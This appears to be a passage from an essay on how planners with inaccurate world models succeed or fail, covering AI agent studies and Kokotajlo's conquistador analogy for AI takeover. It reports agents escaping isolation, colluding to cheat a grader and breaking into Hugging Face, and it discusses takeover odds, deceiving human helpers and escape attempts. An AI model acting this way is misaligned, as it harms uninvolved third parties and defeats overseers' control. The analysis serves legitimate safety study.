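Value equivalence builds on this. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats two models as equivalent if a planner would revise its estimates of how good each state is in the same way with either one, for a chosen set of plans and a chosen set of ways to value states. Proper value equivalence is a later, simpler version. As *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it, a model qualifies if it gives every plan in the chosen set its true value, even if its probabilities are wrong.

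For example, a market stall earns either nothing or £20 a day, with equal chances, but the stallholder believes it earns exactly £10 every day. Her model is wrong about every day but right about the average, so she will make the same choices as she would with the true model if she only wants the highest average income. If she needs £10 by tonight to pay a debt, she will be badly misled, because she will think she is certain to earn it when the chance is only 50%. The navigators' system of *etak* is accurate in a stricter sense, because it is wrong about whether the islands move but gives every bearing and distance correctly.

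According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), earlier work had found that models ignoring aspects of the world unrelated to the task can outperform ordinary models of the same capacity. An ordinary model is meant to predict everything, so a small one may use much of its capacity on details that don't affect any decision.

The difficulty is that someone must choose the set of plans beforehand. Each added plan imposes another condition on the model, and some models that were good enough for the smaller set no longer are. If the planner must correctly value every possible plan for every possible goal, only the true model is good enough. The results above are therefore consistent, because an agent that can handle a very wide range of goals needs nearly the whole model, while an agent with one goal may need very little of it. The agent with one goal will struggle if that goal changes or its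 known route is closed, as happened to the language model that gave directions in Manhattan.

### What a position fix is worth

A planner has to notice a surprise to recover from it. For example, a ship might sail 1,000 km towards an island, steering by a compass that is 5 degrees off. With no other information to reveal the error, it misses the island by 1,000 × sin 5°, or about 87 km.

Now suppose that the crew can find their true position every 100 km and aim afresh at the island, using the same faulty compass. Each new heading is again 5 degrees off, but it corrects for the earlier drift, so the miss depends only on the last leg. That leg is slightly more than 100 km, and the ship misses by about 9 km. To do as well without the nine position fixes, the crew would need a compass about ten times as accurate, with an error of about half a degree. Because the miss depends on the distance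 sailed since the last fix, a 10,000 km voyage with a fix every 100 km would also miss by about 9 km.

A larger target also allows for larger errors in direction. Seabirds that fish up to about 20 miles from land helped Carolinian navigators find islands, so on a 100-mile voyage a navigator could steer 11 degrees off course and still come within the birds' range.

This works only if the crew's position fixes are accurate and arrive in time. If their instrument always places the ship 30 km too far north, they will end up about 30 km south of the island, however often they check. If each fix arrives after the ship has sailed another 100 km, the miss doubles to about 17 km. Delays caused similar problems in the beer game.

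The crew must also be able to undo the error once they find it. If a reef lies 5 km to one side of the route, a ship that drifts that way will hit it about 60 km into a leg, before the next fix. The island must also stay where it is. If the target is instead a fishing fleet that moves 15 km during the last leg, the ship may miss by 15 km more. A fleet that is watching the ship and trying to avoid it can increase the miss further, and earlier fixes cannot prevent this.

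### Feedback that makes beliefs worse

Accurate feedback can still mislead someone who interprets it through a false belief. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack, 2018) analyses the case of a person who overestimates their own ability, never questions that belief, and tries to learn about something else from the results of their work.

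Here is an invented example of how this goes wrong. Suppose a founder's monthly profit equals her ability plus the strength of her market, minus 0.08 times the square of the gap between the scale of her plan and the market's strength. Her ability and the market's strength are both 10, but she is certain her ability is 12. She starts with the correct belief about the market and a plan of scale 10, which is the best plan.

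She expects to earn 22 and earns 20. Since she doesn't doubt her ability, she lowers her estimate of the market to about 8.2 and shrinks her plan to match. The plan is now too small, so her profit falls to about 19.75 when she expected about 20.25. The market now looks even weaker to her, so her estimate falls to 7.8, then to 7.6, and eventually settles at 7.5.

Because she overestimates her ability by 2, she has come to misjudge the market by 2.5, and that error costs her half a point of profit every month. If she had ignored her results and kept to her original plan, her overconfidence would have cost her nothing.

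Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack found that the greater the loss from a badly matched plan, the further an overconfident person's plan ends up from the best one. If the 0.08 in the example becomes 0.12, the founder's final estimate of the market is off by 3.3 instead of 2.5. Underconfidence does much less harm, because the mistakes it leads to partly correct one another. A founder who thought her ability was 8 would overestimate the market by only 1.75.

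Once the overconfident founder's estimate has settled, she expects a profit of 19.5 every month and gets it. Her model is accurate for the plan she follows, but it underestimates the plan she abandoned, which would earn 20 rather than the 19 she expects. She could discover this error only by trying that plan, which looks worse to her.

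## AI agents that work with imperfect world models

Researchers can examine an AI system's world model more closely than a person's mental model. They can train the system on data whose true structure they know, compare its predictions with the truth, and then change its environment to find out which errors matter.

### Directions from an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained the language models whose near-perfect Manhattan directions broke down after small disruptions. They converted records of taxi rides into lists of compass directions, each beginning with an origin and a destination, and trained models to predict the next direction without a map. On journeys outside the training data, the models gave a drivable route at least 96% of the time, and a model trained only on shortest routes found the true shortest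 route 97% of the time.

The researchers tested the maps implied by the models' directions using the fact that a driver's options depend only on their location and destination. If two routes lead to the same corner, the same onward routes should be possible after both. The shortest-route model scored only 0.10 on a test of this, where a true map would score 1. The researchers also drew the street maps that best fitted the models' directions, and these contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

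The researchers then overrode the model's directions at random, with a 1% chance at each step, replacing the direction with another legal one and leaving the model to find its way from there. (In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa described this as closing 1% of the streets.) The shortest-route model completed 69% of its journeys. Journeys in its training data averaged about 40 directions, so about two-thirds of similar journeys (0.99<sup>40</sup> is 67%) would have had no override. The model apparently got lost on nearly every journey with even one override.

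Another model, trained on random routes through the city, did far better. It completed 99% of its journeys when the researchers overrode 1% of its directions, and 97% when they overrode half. Its map was also incoherent, since it failed the same-corner test about half the time. Its greater size and much larger training set, compared with the shortest-route model, are probably not the main reasons for its success, because a third model of the same size, trained on slightly varied shortest routes, completed only 52% of its journeys with 1% of its directions overridden.

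Random wandering includes situations that an efficient driver never meets, such as heading away from the destination. The model trained on it had a world model with poor coherence but good coverage, and it needed that coverage to recover from detours. MIT's account therefore overstates the result when it says that detours caused all the navigation models to fail. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games failed immediately when they changed some of its moves, while one trained on artificially generated games kept making legal moves.

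They also gave simple seating puzzles to GPT-4, a leading language model at the time. It solved all of them but scored 0.21 on the equivalent of the same-corner test, so taxi routes were not the only task where a model gave good answers despite an incoherent world model.

### The least accurate model that planned best

Planning differs somewhat from giving directions from memory, because a planner imagines the results of several actions and picks the best. LeWorldModel plans this way, turning each image of its surroundings into a list of 192 numbers and predicting how an action will change the list. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) describes an independent attempt to reproduce its performance in TwoRoom, a simulated arena of two rooms joined by a single door, where a dot has to reach a target.

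To plan, the program simulates 300 sequences of actions and keeps the 30 whose predicted results look closest to the target. It then generates 300 new sequences resembling those 30, and repeats this process 30 times. It carries out the best plan, which covers 25 steps, and plans again from the dot's new position.

Singh compared three versions of the model. The table gives each version's one-step prediction error, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than assuming that nothing moves. Each success rate comes from 50 attempts.

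| Version | One-step error | Targets 25 steps away | Targets 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 80% |
| The original developers' version | 0.410 | 84% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 26% |

More accurate versions did better on nearby targets, but the least accurate version did best by a wide margin on distant ones. The other two mostly went the wrong way. When Singh allowed only 50 steps, they finished an average of 117 and 123 units from the target, farther than a dot moving at random (111 units). The least accurate version finished 41 units away.

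Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, traced the failures to the way the planner ranked its imagined results. The corrected version's predictions were good enough. Even 75 steps ahead, three times as far as the planner ever looked, their error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. But the planner judged how close a result was to the target by comparing two lists of numbers, and the difference between them grew with real distance only up to about 80 units. It then levelled off, and shrank slightly beyond about 120. A plan that moved the dot from 110 to 200 units away from the target could therefore look like progress.

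In the least accurate version, the difference between the lists kept growing with real distance. Across four versions, Singh found that the more closely this difference tracked real distance, the more often the version reached distant targets. Singh also writes that the less accurately a version predicted, the more often it succeeded. This isn't quite right, because the most accurate version did slightly better than the original developers' version.

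Singh then kept the corrected world model and changed only the ranking. One replacement worked out the dot's position from the list of numbers and measured its straight-line distance to the target, which raised success on distant targets from 26% to 88%. Another learned from recordings of the dot moving around to estimate how many steps apart two images were. It raised success to 98%, the same as for nearby targets. It was worse than the first at judging straight-line distance, but it treated places on the far side of the wall, which the dot has to reach through the door, as about 24% further away than places in the same room at the same straight-line distance.

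Accurate prediction still mattered. When Singh tried the second replacement on the original developers' version, success on distant targets rose only from 14% to 34%, because that version's predictions drifted away from anything in the recordings and the new ranking misjudged them. The simpler straight-line ranking reached 70%. Singh concludes that the most accurate model plans best when it has a sound way of ranking plans. The experiments support this only in part, because Singh did not try either replacement on the least accurate version, which reached 80% with the original ranking.

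TwoRoom is also a toy environment, each version was trained only once, and accuracy was not the only difference between versions, since the least accurate one predicted from one image at a time and the other two used three. Still, judging the versions by one-step error would have led to the wrong choice of long-range planner. It also would not have shown that a change outside the world model could raise the corrected version's success from 26% to 98%.

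### An exact simulator that hardly helped

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that can process both images and text. Each agent had access to a perfect world model, which should help a lot if a poor world model is what holds agents back. Before acting, an agent could try an action in an exact copy of its surroundings and see what would happen. The four kinds of task were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto marked squares.

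Six of the nine models did worse on average with the simulator than without it, by 4 to 8 percentage points, and one model's average didn't change. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved, by 1 and 2 points. GPT-5 gained 12 points on the frozen lake task but lost 3 on navigation. When the researchers required agents to simulate an action before taking it, performance fell further.

Some models rarely used the simulator, including GPT-5, which used it in about a fifth of its attempts. But using it more didn't solve the problem. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all of its attempts and lost the most. Agents that called it many times in one attempt also tended to fail, though this may be partly because they called it more when already stuck.

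Qian and colleagues used another language model to help sort the causes of these failures. Agents often planned over and over without moving, or misread what the simulator showed them. Many used it to confirm an action they had already chosen instead of comparing several. These agents resembled the mayors in Dörner's Lohhausen simulation who treated their first guess as the truth. The students in Gary and Wood's experiment, by contrast, earned much more after receiving a diagram of the main causal relationships. One possible reason is that the diagram showed them which relationships mattered, whereas the user of a simulator has to work out what to test.

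The result is evidence that today's agents need more than an accurate world model to carry out long plans, at least when someone else supplies the model. But all nine AI models tested are well behind today's best, and the researchers left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost. GPT-5 was the strongest of the nine and one of only two that gained anything from the simulator, so newer models may make better use of one. The researchers suggest training agents in when to simulate and what to query, since none of the nine had such training.

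### Failures that differ from one attempt to the next

An agent that fails may do so in the same way every time or in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which of these happens as tasks get longer. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. If an archer's arrows land an average of 3 cm left of centre and scatter around that point with a standard deviation of 4 cm, the average squared error is 3² + 4² = 25, of which 16, or 64%, is variance. Hägele and colleagues call this share *error-incoherence*. It differs from the coherence of a world model, which is whether the model's parts agree with one another.

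The researchers gave models each question or task at least 30 times. These were science and general-knowledge tests, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading systems in mid-2025. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

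Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain part of this. But the pattern also appeared among repeated attempts at the same question, where the longer half were about as accurate as the shorter half and had more scattered errors. Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, though on the hardest questions their errors were no more consistent, and sometimes less so.

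Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a published critique, objects that their measure can't support this, because error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that is random, regardless of how large the error is. A model that hardly ever made a mistake would count as almost completely incoherent if its few mistakes were random, but it could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. A broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The critique also argues that the results on model size are mixed and lean against the original claim that larger models are often less coherent.

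In a reply, the paper's team accepted some of this criticism, including that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent AI. They noted that they had not studied other kinds of coherence, such as how few errors a model makes. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence" but still predicts that AI systems will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

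The critique does not dispute the finding about length, which Hägele and colleagues call their most robust. The finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because scattered errors are easier to overcome by trying again if failures are independent across attempts. Ten attempts may do no better than one if an agent fails because of a false belief that it brings to each.

The researchers found that averaging the answers from several attempts reduced the variance about as quickly as theory predicts, with ten attempts removing roughly nine-tenths of it. They note that this is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, which can't return to its starting point after each attempt.

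### Proofs and shops

In mathematics, an agent can return to its starting point as often as it likes. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. They proved that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, even if the outside force on the fluid is smooth.

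A computer has checked the proof. A proof checker accepts an argument only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it catches a mistake almost at once and never accepts a wrong step because it sounds plausible. Failed attempts use only time and computing power. Thousands of agents can therefore pursue bad ideas, contradict one another and forget what they have tried, as long as one of them eventually finds a correct argument. It even helps if the agents make different mistakes, because if they all made the same one, they would all get stuck in the same place.

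The checker does not show which line of argument to try next, and the agents may have had help choosing one. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it. If he is right, the agents started with an unusually good idea of which approach to try, and their success is weaker evidence of how well they could work through an unfamiliar problem on their own.

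Agents that run shops get much less help from their surroundings. In the 2025 trial that Marcus cites, Anthropic and the safety-testing company Andon Labs put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was little more than a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payments, but the model had to manage the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. The model lost money, and Anthropic reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for much less than they had cost. Anthropic also reports that the model claimed for a time to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

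Unlike a proof checker, which can't be persuaded, these customers profited from the shopkeeper's mistakes. A discount could also please a customer immediately, but its effect on profits appeared only when someone added up the accounts, so the agent's fastest feedback was misleading.

Anthropic then changed several things, including the model, and gave the shopkeeper a second AI agent as its boss. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80%, that the agent gave away half as many items, and that the shop began to make a profit. Because so much changed at once, it is unclear from the trial whether the newer model understood the business better or the new arrangements prevented its worst mistakes. The Decoder still saw deep flaws in the agents' ability to work on their own.

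Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, describes a larger trial by Andon Labs at a café in Stockholm. The Gemini agent set up the business well. It arranged electricity and internet access, advertised for staff, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was worse at running the café day to day. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu.

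Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought the agent forgot its earlier orders once they no longer fitted in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Players of the beer game made a similar mistake when they gave too little weight to beer already on its way. A list of past orders would probably have prevented much of the waste, even if the agent's understanding of cafés had not otherwise improved.

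The café had taken in $5,700 in about four weeks and spent more than $16,000. That comparison is harsh, since a new café has to pay for much of its equipment before it sells anything. But it probably matters that set-up tasks can be finished one at a time, as when a permit is granted or refused. Stock decisions overlap, so the right order for tomorrow depends on what the agent has already ordered and what the café has sold.

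The newest models have not solved this kind of problem either. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, agents think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. One sold funeral programmes and lost $503 after two sales. Another made four sales but lost $177. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent very little on advertising.

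The agents' losses are weak evidence that they misunderstood their markets. The test lasted 77 hours, and its rules barred the agents from contacting potential customers who had not approached them. Nobody ran the same test with human founders, so we can't compare the agents' losses with theirs. Selling nothing, as the winner did, made sense if the only goal was to lose as little as possible by the end of the third day, but a business that sells nothing can hardly learn what customers want.

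The proof and the shop trials also differ in too many ways to show that feedback alone explains their different results. OpenAI used thousands of agents on one problem, while each shop trial used only a few, and mathematics may suit language models better than shopkeeping for other reasons. The contrast does fit the earlier experiments, in which people did well without much understanding when they could see the effect of an action immediately and start again after a mistake. It also means that an agent's success on hard problems with exact checks is a poor guide to how it will do where nobody can check its work as exactly.

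### Harm without success

The failures in all of these cases did little damage to anyone outside the trial, unlike an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks and had accidentally given many of them impossible ones. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and began working together to cheat the program that graded them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and broke into its systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the events up to 13 July in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

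The agents acted for days on the false belief that the grading program would check how they had arrived at their answers and would not count any obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have passed with answers they already had. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about how the grading worked. By the end of the period Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents had not found a general way to cheat the grading program.

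The belief was hard to correct because the agents could not see how the program graded them, and an agent normally stopped running once it had submitted its work. They got the belief from a research paper about the test, which was a reasonable source. A better model of the grading would have removed their main reason for attacking Hugging Face, though it probably would not have made them behave honestly, since they were already looking for ways to cheat.

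The investigators had over a thousand very long records to examine and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their work did not cover events after 13 July. OpenAI says the agents under investigation compromised more of its systems after that date, so they may have come closer to their aim.

Even so, the incident is difficult to fit into the argument for the accuracy requirement, which concerns whether a dangerous plan succeeds. The agents' overall plan had failed by the end of the period, and it rested on a mistake about the grading, which was what they most wanted to understand. But one step in that plan, the break-in at Hugging Face, succeeded and harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. The agents must have known enough about the systems they attacked to carry out that step, or corrected their mistakes quickly enough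 as they went. Their mistake about the grading did not protect Hugging Face, because they could break in without being right about their reason for doing it.

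## Whether the human cases carry over to AI planners

Daniel Kokotajlo's February 2020 AI Impacts essay treats Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque as precedents for an AI takeover. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described the view he was arguing against, which was that a new AI would start out in a laboratory with very little money or power, and so would need godlike intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. He thought the conquistadors were counterexamples. The accuracy requirement was not his main target, and the conquistadors' lack of knowledge was only one part of his argument, but it is the part that bears on planners with poor world models.

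### The argument from precedent

Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly despite having a tiny share of the world's resources, only modestly better technology and cunning than its opponents, very little data about the region, and serious quarrels within its own ranks. He thought this made it less implausible that a small AI could take over the world in mildly favourable circumstances.

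Kokotajlo imagined an AI that knows only a few general facts about its creators, works out that it is in a training environment, and hacks its way out. He argued that such an AI might still be dangerous if it is good at learning, because Cortés also had to learn about local rivalries and customs as he went. On this view, a planner can start out ignorant and learn what it needs on the way, whereas the accuracy requirement is that it have an accurate model from the start.

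In his talk, he explained why this might work. He described a military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you, in which each victory brings allies for the next fight. A planner that works this way only needs to be right about the next city or ally, not foresee the whole conquest, and it finds out fairly soon whether it was right.

Kokotajlo also asked readers to imagine Cortés giving his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and leaving. He doubted that they would have taken over Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than he did. He guessed that they would have lacked experience of conquest, which the Spanish had gained in places like the Canary Islands and the Portuguese along the coast of Africa. If he is right, knowing how conquests work mattered more than knowing Mexico. But this is only an intuition, and historians who see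 the war as one among local peoples might expect 500 Tlaxcalans with horses and steel to have done well.

He acknowledged that he was not a historian, that he had not investigated the essay's cases in detail, and that they didn't prove anything about AI.

### Disease, and a caveat that Kokotajlo withdrew

Matthew Barnett and a reader called Lucy.ea8 objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. Critics pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had weapons no better than those of the Aztecs and Incas. Africans already had some immunity to the diseases Europeans carried, and Europeans had little immunity to African diseases. On this account, Cortés and Pizarro beat societies that were already collapsing, so their victories are a poor precedent for an AI facing a healthy society.

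Part of the disagreement was about how much of Cortés's success disease could explain. Suppose that he defeated an opponent 10,000 times his size, and that disease had removed 90% of its strength. He would still have defeated an opponent 1,000 times his size, which is almost as surprising. The critics replied that a society that loses most of its people loses a much larger share of its strength, because nobody is left to give orders or organise the food supply.

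Kokotajlo added a caveat to his conclusion, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least". He later withdrew it, saying that he had read three long history books and that his original claims were correct.

Before reading a long nineteenth-century history of the conquests, he gave an 80% chance, in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, that he would come to believe Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease. After reading it, he did believe this, and thought the chance might even have been above 50%. His main reason was that Cortés had ruled all of Mexico for several months before the disease arrived. But Townsend thinks Cortés invented that claim for the king. She agrees that disease did not decide the war in Mexico, so the withdrawal may be justified there for a different reason. It is harder to justify for Peru, where an epidemic probably brought on the civil war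 that Pizarro exploited.

Another critic, replying to the predictions, doubted that these were conquests in the usual sense, because Cortés and Pizarro had destroyed fairly new and very unpopular empires with the help of local allies. The Spanish did much worse against the Maya, who had no single ruler to capture, and Portugal held some ports but achieved little in Japan or China. Kokotajlo answered that what matters is when the victims lose any realistic chance of driving the invaders out, even if full control takes another century. That is a sensible standard for someone worried about losing control of AI. But later generations built much of the Spanish empire, so the precedents are better evidence about seizing a position than about carrying out a plan from beginning to end.

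### Knowledge of people

Cortés knew little about Mexico, but he knew a lot about rulers, subjects and soldiers in general. He could expect that cities paying tribute might resent it and that capturing a king would confuse the king's followers. People who hold false theories about nature or geography often have accurate expectations about how others will behave, because they have lived among other people all their lives.

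A language model has read far more about people than any conquistador had, and its knowledge of human behaviour probably covers more than any one person's. But an agent can still fail to use that knowledge under pressure, as one did when employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. A person who has been talked into a bad deal usually becomes warier, while an agent may forget the episode once it no longer fits in its context window.

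Success also depends on what the other side knows. According to *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. Atahualpa went to meet Pizarro with largely unarmed followers. An AI planning a takeover would face better-informed opponents. People have been writing about such takeovers for decades, and the AI's developers can run copies of it through staged situations and read the records afterwards. No AI has any experience of taking over the world, as Kokotajlo acknowledged, though he thought greater intelligence might make up for that. The Aztecs had good information about Cortés from the beginning and still lost, so forewarning is only a partial defence.

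### Allies who know the ground

Cortés could rely on what the Tlaxcalans knew about the country. An AI could get some local knowledge without allies, from maps, company accounts and software manuals online, but it would need human help for the rest. Kokotajlo suggested that a takeover might look more like a conflict between groups of humans than a war between humans and robots, with the winners' AI advisers gradually becoming the real rulers.

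That suggestion strengthens the analogy, since people already give AI agents access to their accounts and act on their advice. But the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and they did not expect to become subjects of Spain. Human helpers who knew what an AI intended would have much less reason to join it, so it would have to deceive them or find people who thought they could control it. Deception is difficult to keep up over a long plan because each lie has to fit the others, so an AI that relied on it would need a world model that was coherent as well as accurate.

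An AI may also be able to work with copies of itself. Copies are easy to recruit, as the 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed. But they mostly know what the original knows, so they can't supply the local knowledge that made the Tlaxcalans valuable. They may also share its mistakes, as many of the agents in that attack shared a false belief about the grading.

### Inherited skills and planning as habit

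The conquistadors inherited ways of sailing, fighting and taking hostages, much as the Carolinian navigators learned their star bearings from teachers. Earlier people had corrected these methods by trial and error, so part of the accuracy was in the methods rather than in their users' beliefs.

One view of human planning holds that people rarely plan far ahead by imagining the results of their actions, and that their apparent long-term planning is mostly habits picked up from others. Over many generations, people copied those who did well, so the surviving habits tend to serve long-term goals even when nobody following them is thinking about those goals. For example, a young woman pays into a pension because her employer enrols new staff and her parents told her to. She can't have learned from experience that it pays off, since she has never been old.

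The argument for this view is that people have great trouble learning from consequences that arrive long after the action. Players of the beer game couldn't learn from consequences delayed by four weeks, so it seems unlikely that each person works out alone how to act on outcomes decades away. In the wheel experiment, a chain of people also improved a design without coming to understand it much better.

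The view rests heavily on introspection, though, and seems too strong. The founders who learned to write down and test their theories did better than those who relied on intuition, so some people do reason about distant results, and it helps them. Cortés used familiar methods but combined them in an unfamiliar order, and he had not learned from his parents to build a fleet to fight on an inland lake. Habit probably explains a large part of human planning, especially in familiar situations, but much less of what people do when a plan breaks down.

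If habit explains much of this success, the human cases give less support to the idea that a lone planner with a poor model can succeed at long-term plans, because human planners relied on a culture that had already removed many of the worst mistakes. But an AI's poor world model would also be less of an obstacle. A language model learns from the written record of human methods, so it may be able to follow them with no more understanding than people have. It could then be competent at stealing a password or running a company's advertising, which people have described at length, and much less competent at a plan that nobody has tried.

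Written methods also leave things out, and a model doesn't always use the methods it knows. For example, the café agent lost track of its orders.

### Whether smarter agents are less coherent

If people act largely on habits from many sources, they should often be inconsistent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2023 that this is reassuring about AI, because many fears about AI assume that a very intelligent system will relentlessly pursue one goal. He proposed the hot mess theory, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, meaning that a single, consistent set of goals explains their behaviour less well. A system could be coherent in this sense and still have a world model whose parts contradict one another.

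Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by asking 14 scientists he knew for their opinions, without telling them his hypothesis. Four of them listed 60 well-known AI models, living things, people and institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence. Nobody did both rankings, though one person who helped make the list also ranked it. Among living creatures, among organisations and among AI models, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. He concluded, as Hägele and colleagues later did, that AI failures were more likely to resemble industrial accidents.

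The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so it is not clear what the coherence ranking measured. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that a crow may look less coherent than a sea anemone only because people find it harder to understand what the crow is doing.

The list of organisations may also have produced a false pattern. People list organisations they have heard of, and an organisation can become famous by being clever or single-minded. Those that are neither rarely make the list, so cleverness and single-mindedness will tend to look negatively correlated among famous organisations even if they are unrelated among organisations in general.

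Critics also made the more basic point that, even if the pattern holds, a system's danger depends on how much influence it has over its surroundings. Humans are their obvious example. People are inconsistent and often defeat their own purposes, but they build roads and helicopters, and they have changed the world far more than any other animal. An amoeba may pursue its few goals more consistently than a person does, but a person can still kill it with bleach.

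Sohl-Dickstein anticipated part of this when he suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. If total capability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent fraction falls from 90% to 30%, effective capability still rises from 9 to 30. Some critics added that developers train AI systems to complete tasks, which rewards effective capability rather than intelligence alone.

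The reply about influence shows that incoherence doesn't make a powerful system safe, but not that an incoherent system can carry out a long plan. The person with the bleach wasn't planning anything about amoebas, and people acquired their power over other species through many generations of work. Both sides accept that an inconsistent AI could do serious damage, and they differ mainly about how much. The later measurements of random errors don't settle this, because they concern how AI systems fail rather than how much influence they have when they succeed.

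### What one counterexample can prove

The conquistadors are useful for showing what is possible, but much less useful for forecasting. Likewise, the few people who have survived falls from aircraft without a parachute show that survival is possible, not that it is likely. In a discussion of *Stuxnet, Not Skynet*, an essay about how AI might disempower humanity, one reader drew a similar distinction between forecasting and exploratory engineering, which means working out whether something is possible, often under assumptions that almost nobody expects to hold.

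Cortés may be the best human counterexample to the strict version of the accuracy requirement. He knew very little about Mexico when he landed, and his plan to govern through Moctezuma failed, but he still won the empire within about two years of landing. A defender of the requirement can fairly reply that his model had become accurate enough by the final siege, but must then give up the claim that he needed an accurate model before he began.

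A defender can also say that the requirement applies only to AI, which lacks the allies and inherited skills that made up for Cortés's ignorance. This defence is more promising, but it implies that an AI with a poor world model would be safe because it had no one to help it, and would stop being safe if people gave it helpers, money and good instructions.

Estimating the odds requires counting failures, and the estimate depends heavily on what the count includes. Kokotajlo denied cherry-picking his cases. After choosing Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that there would be a third conqueror like them, and then found Albuquerque. But someone who searches for successful conquerors will find them, however many others failed. His essay also says that Albuquerque completed his plan by 1513, but Albuquerque failed to take Aden that year.

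The Spanish attacked two great empires in the Americas, and both fell. Pizarro needed three expeditions, so counting by expedition gives two successes out of four. When someone at the talk asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve other parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Including them gives two successes out of 10 to 16, or 13% to 20%. Many of those parties failed because there was no empire where they were looking, so they are only partly comparable. None of these figures compares leaders who had accurate beliefs with leaders who didn't, and only such a comparison could show how much accuracy improves the odds.

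### Many attempts at long odds

Low odds offer less protection when there are many attempts. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. The attempts could all come from one planner, or from many AI systems, run by different companies, that each try once.

The formula fails if the attempts share a cause of failure. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a company's security has a hole, and an AI finds the hole half the time if it exists. A single attempt then succeeds 1% of the time, as before. But the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is only about 2%, because none of them can work if there is no hole. Copies of one AI that share a false belief can all fail together in the same way.

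Dependence between attempts can also help the planner. Pizarro learned from Cortés and from his own two failures. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, ten attempts give a 43% chance of at least one success, compared with 10% if it stayed at 1%. Defenders can learn too, and Albuquerque found Aden better fortified when he came back.

A failure may also end the series of attempts, because developers who catch an AI trying to escape can shut it down, retrain it or close the gap it used. The table shows the chance that a planner succeeds at least once in up to 100 attempts, if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, for different probabilities that a failure ends the series.

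| Chance that a failure ends the series | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

Catching even one failed attempt in ten therefore removes most of the benefit of repetition. This gives developers a reason to look for small, clumsy attempts and to treat each one as a warning about other copies of the same system. The table's figures apply only if stopping one attempt stops all the later ones, which would not happen if those came from different systems or from copies outside the developers' control.

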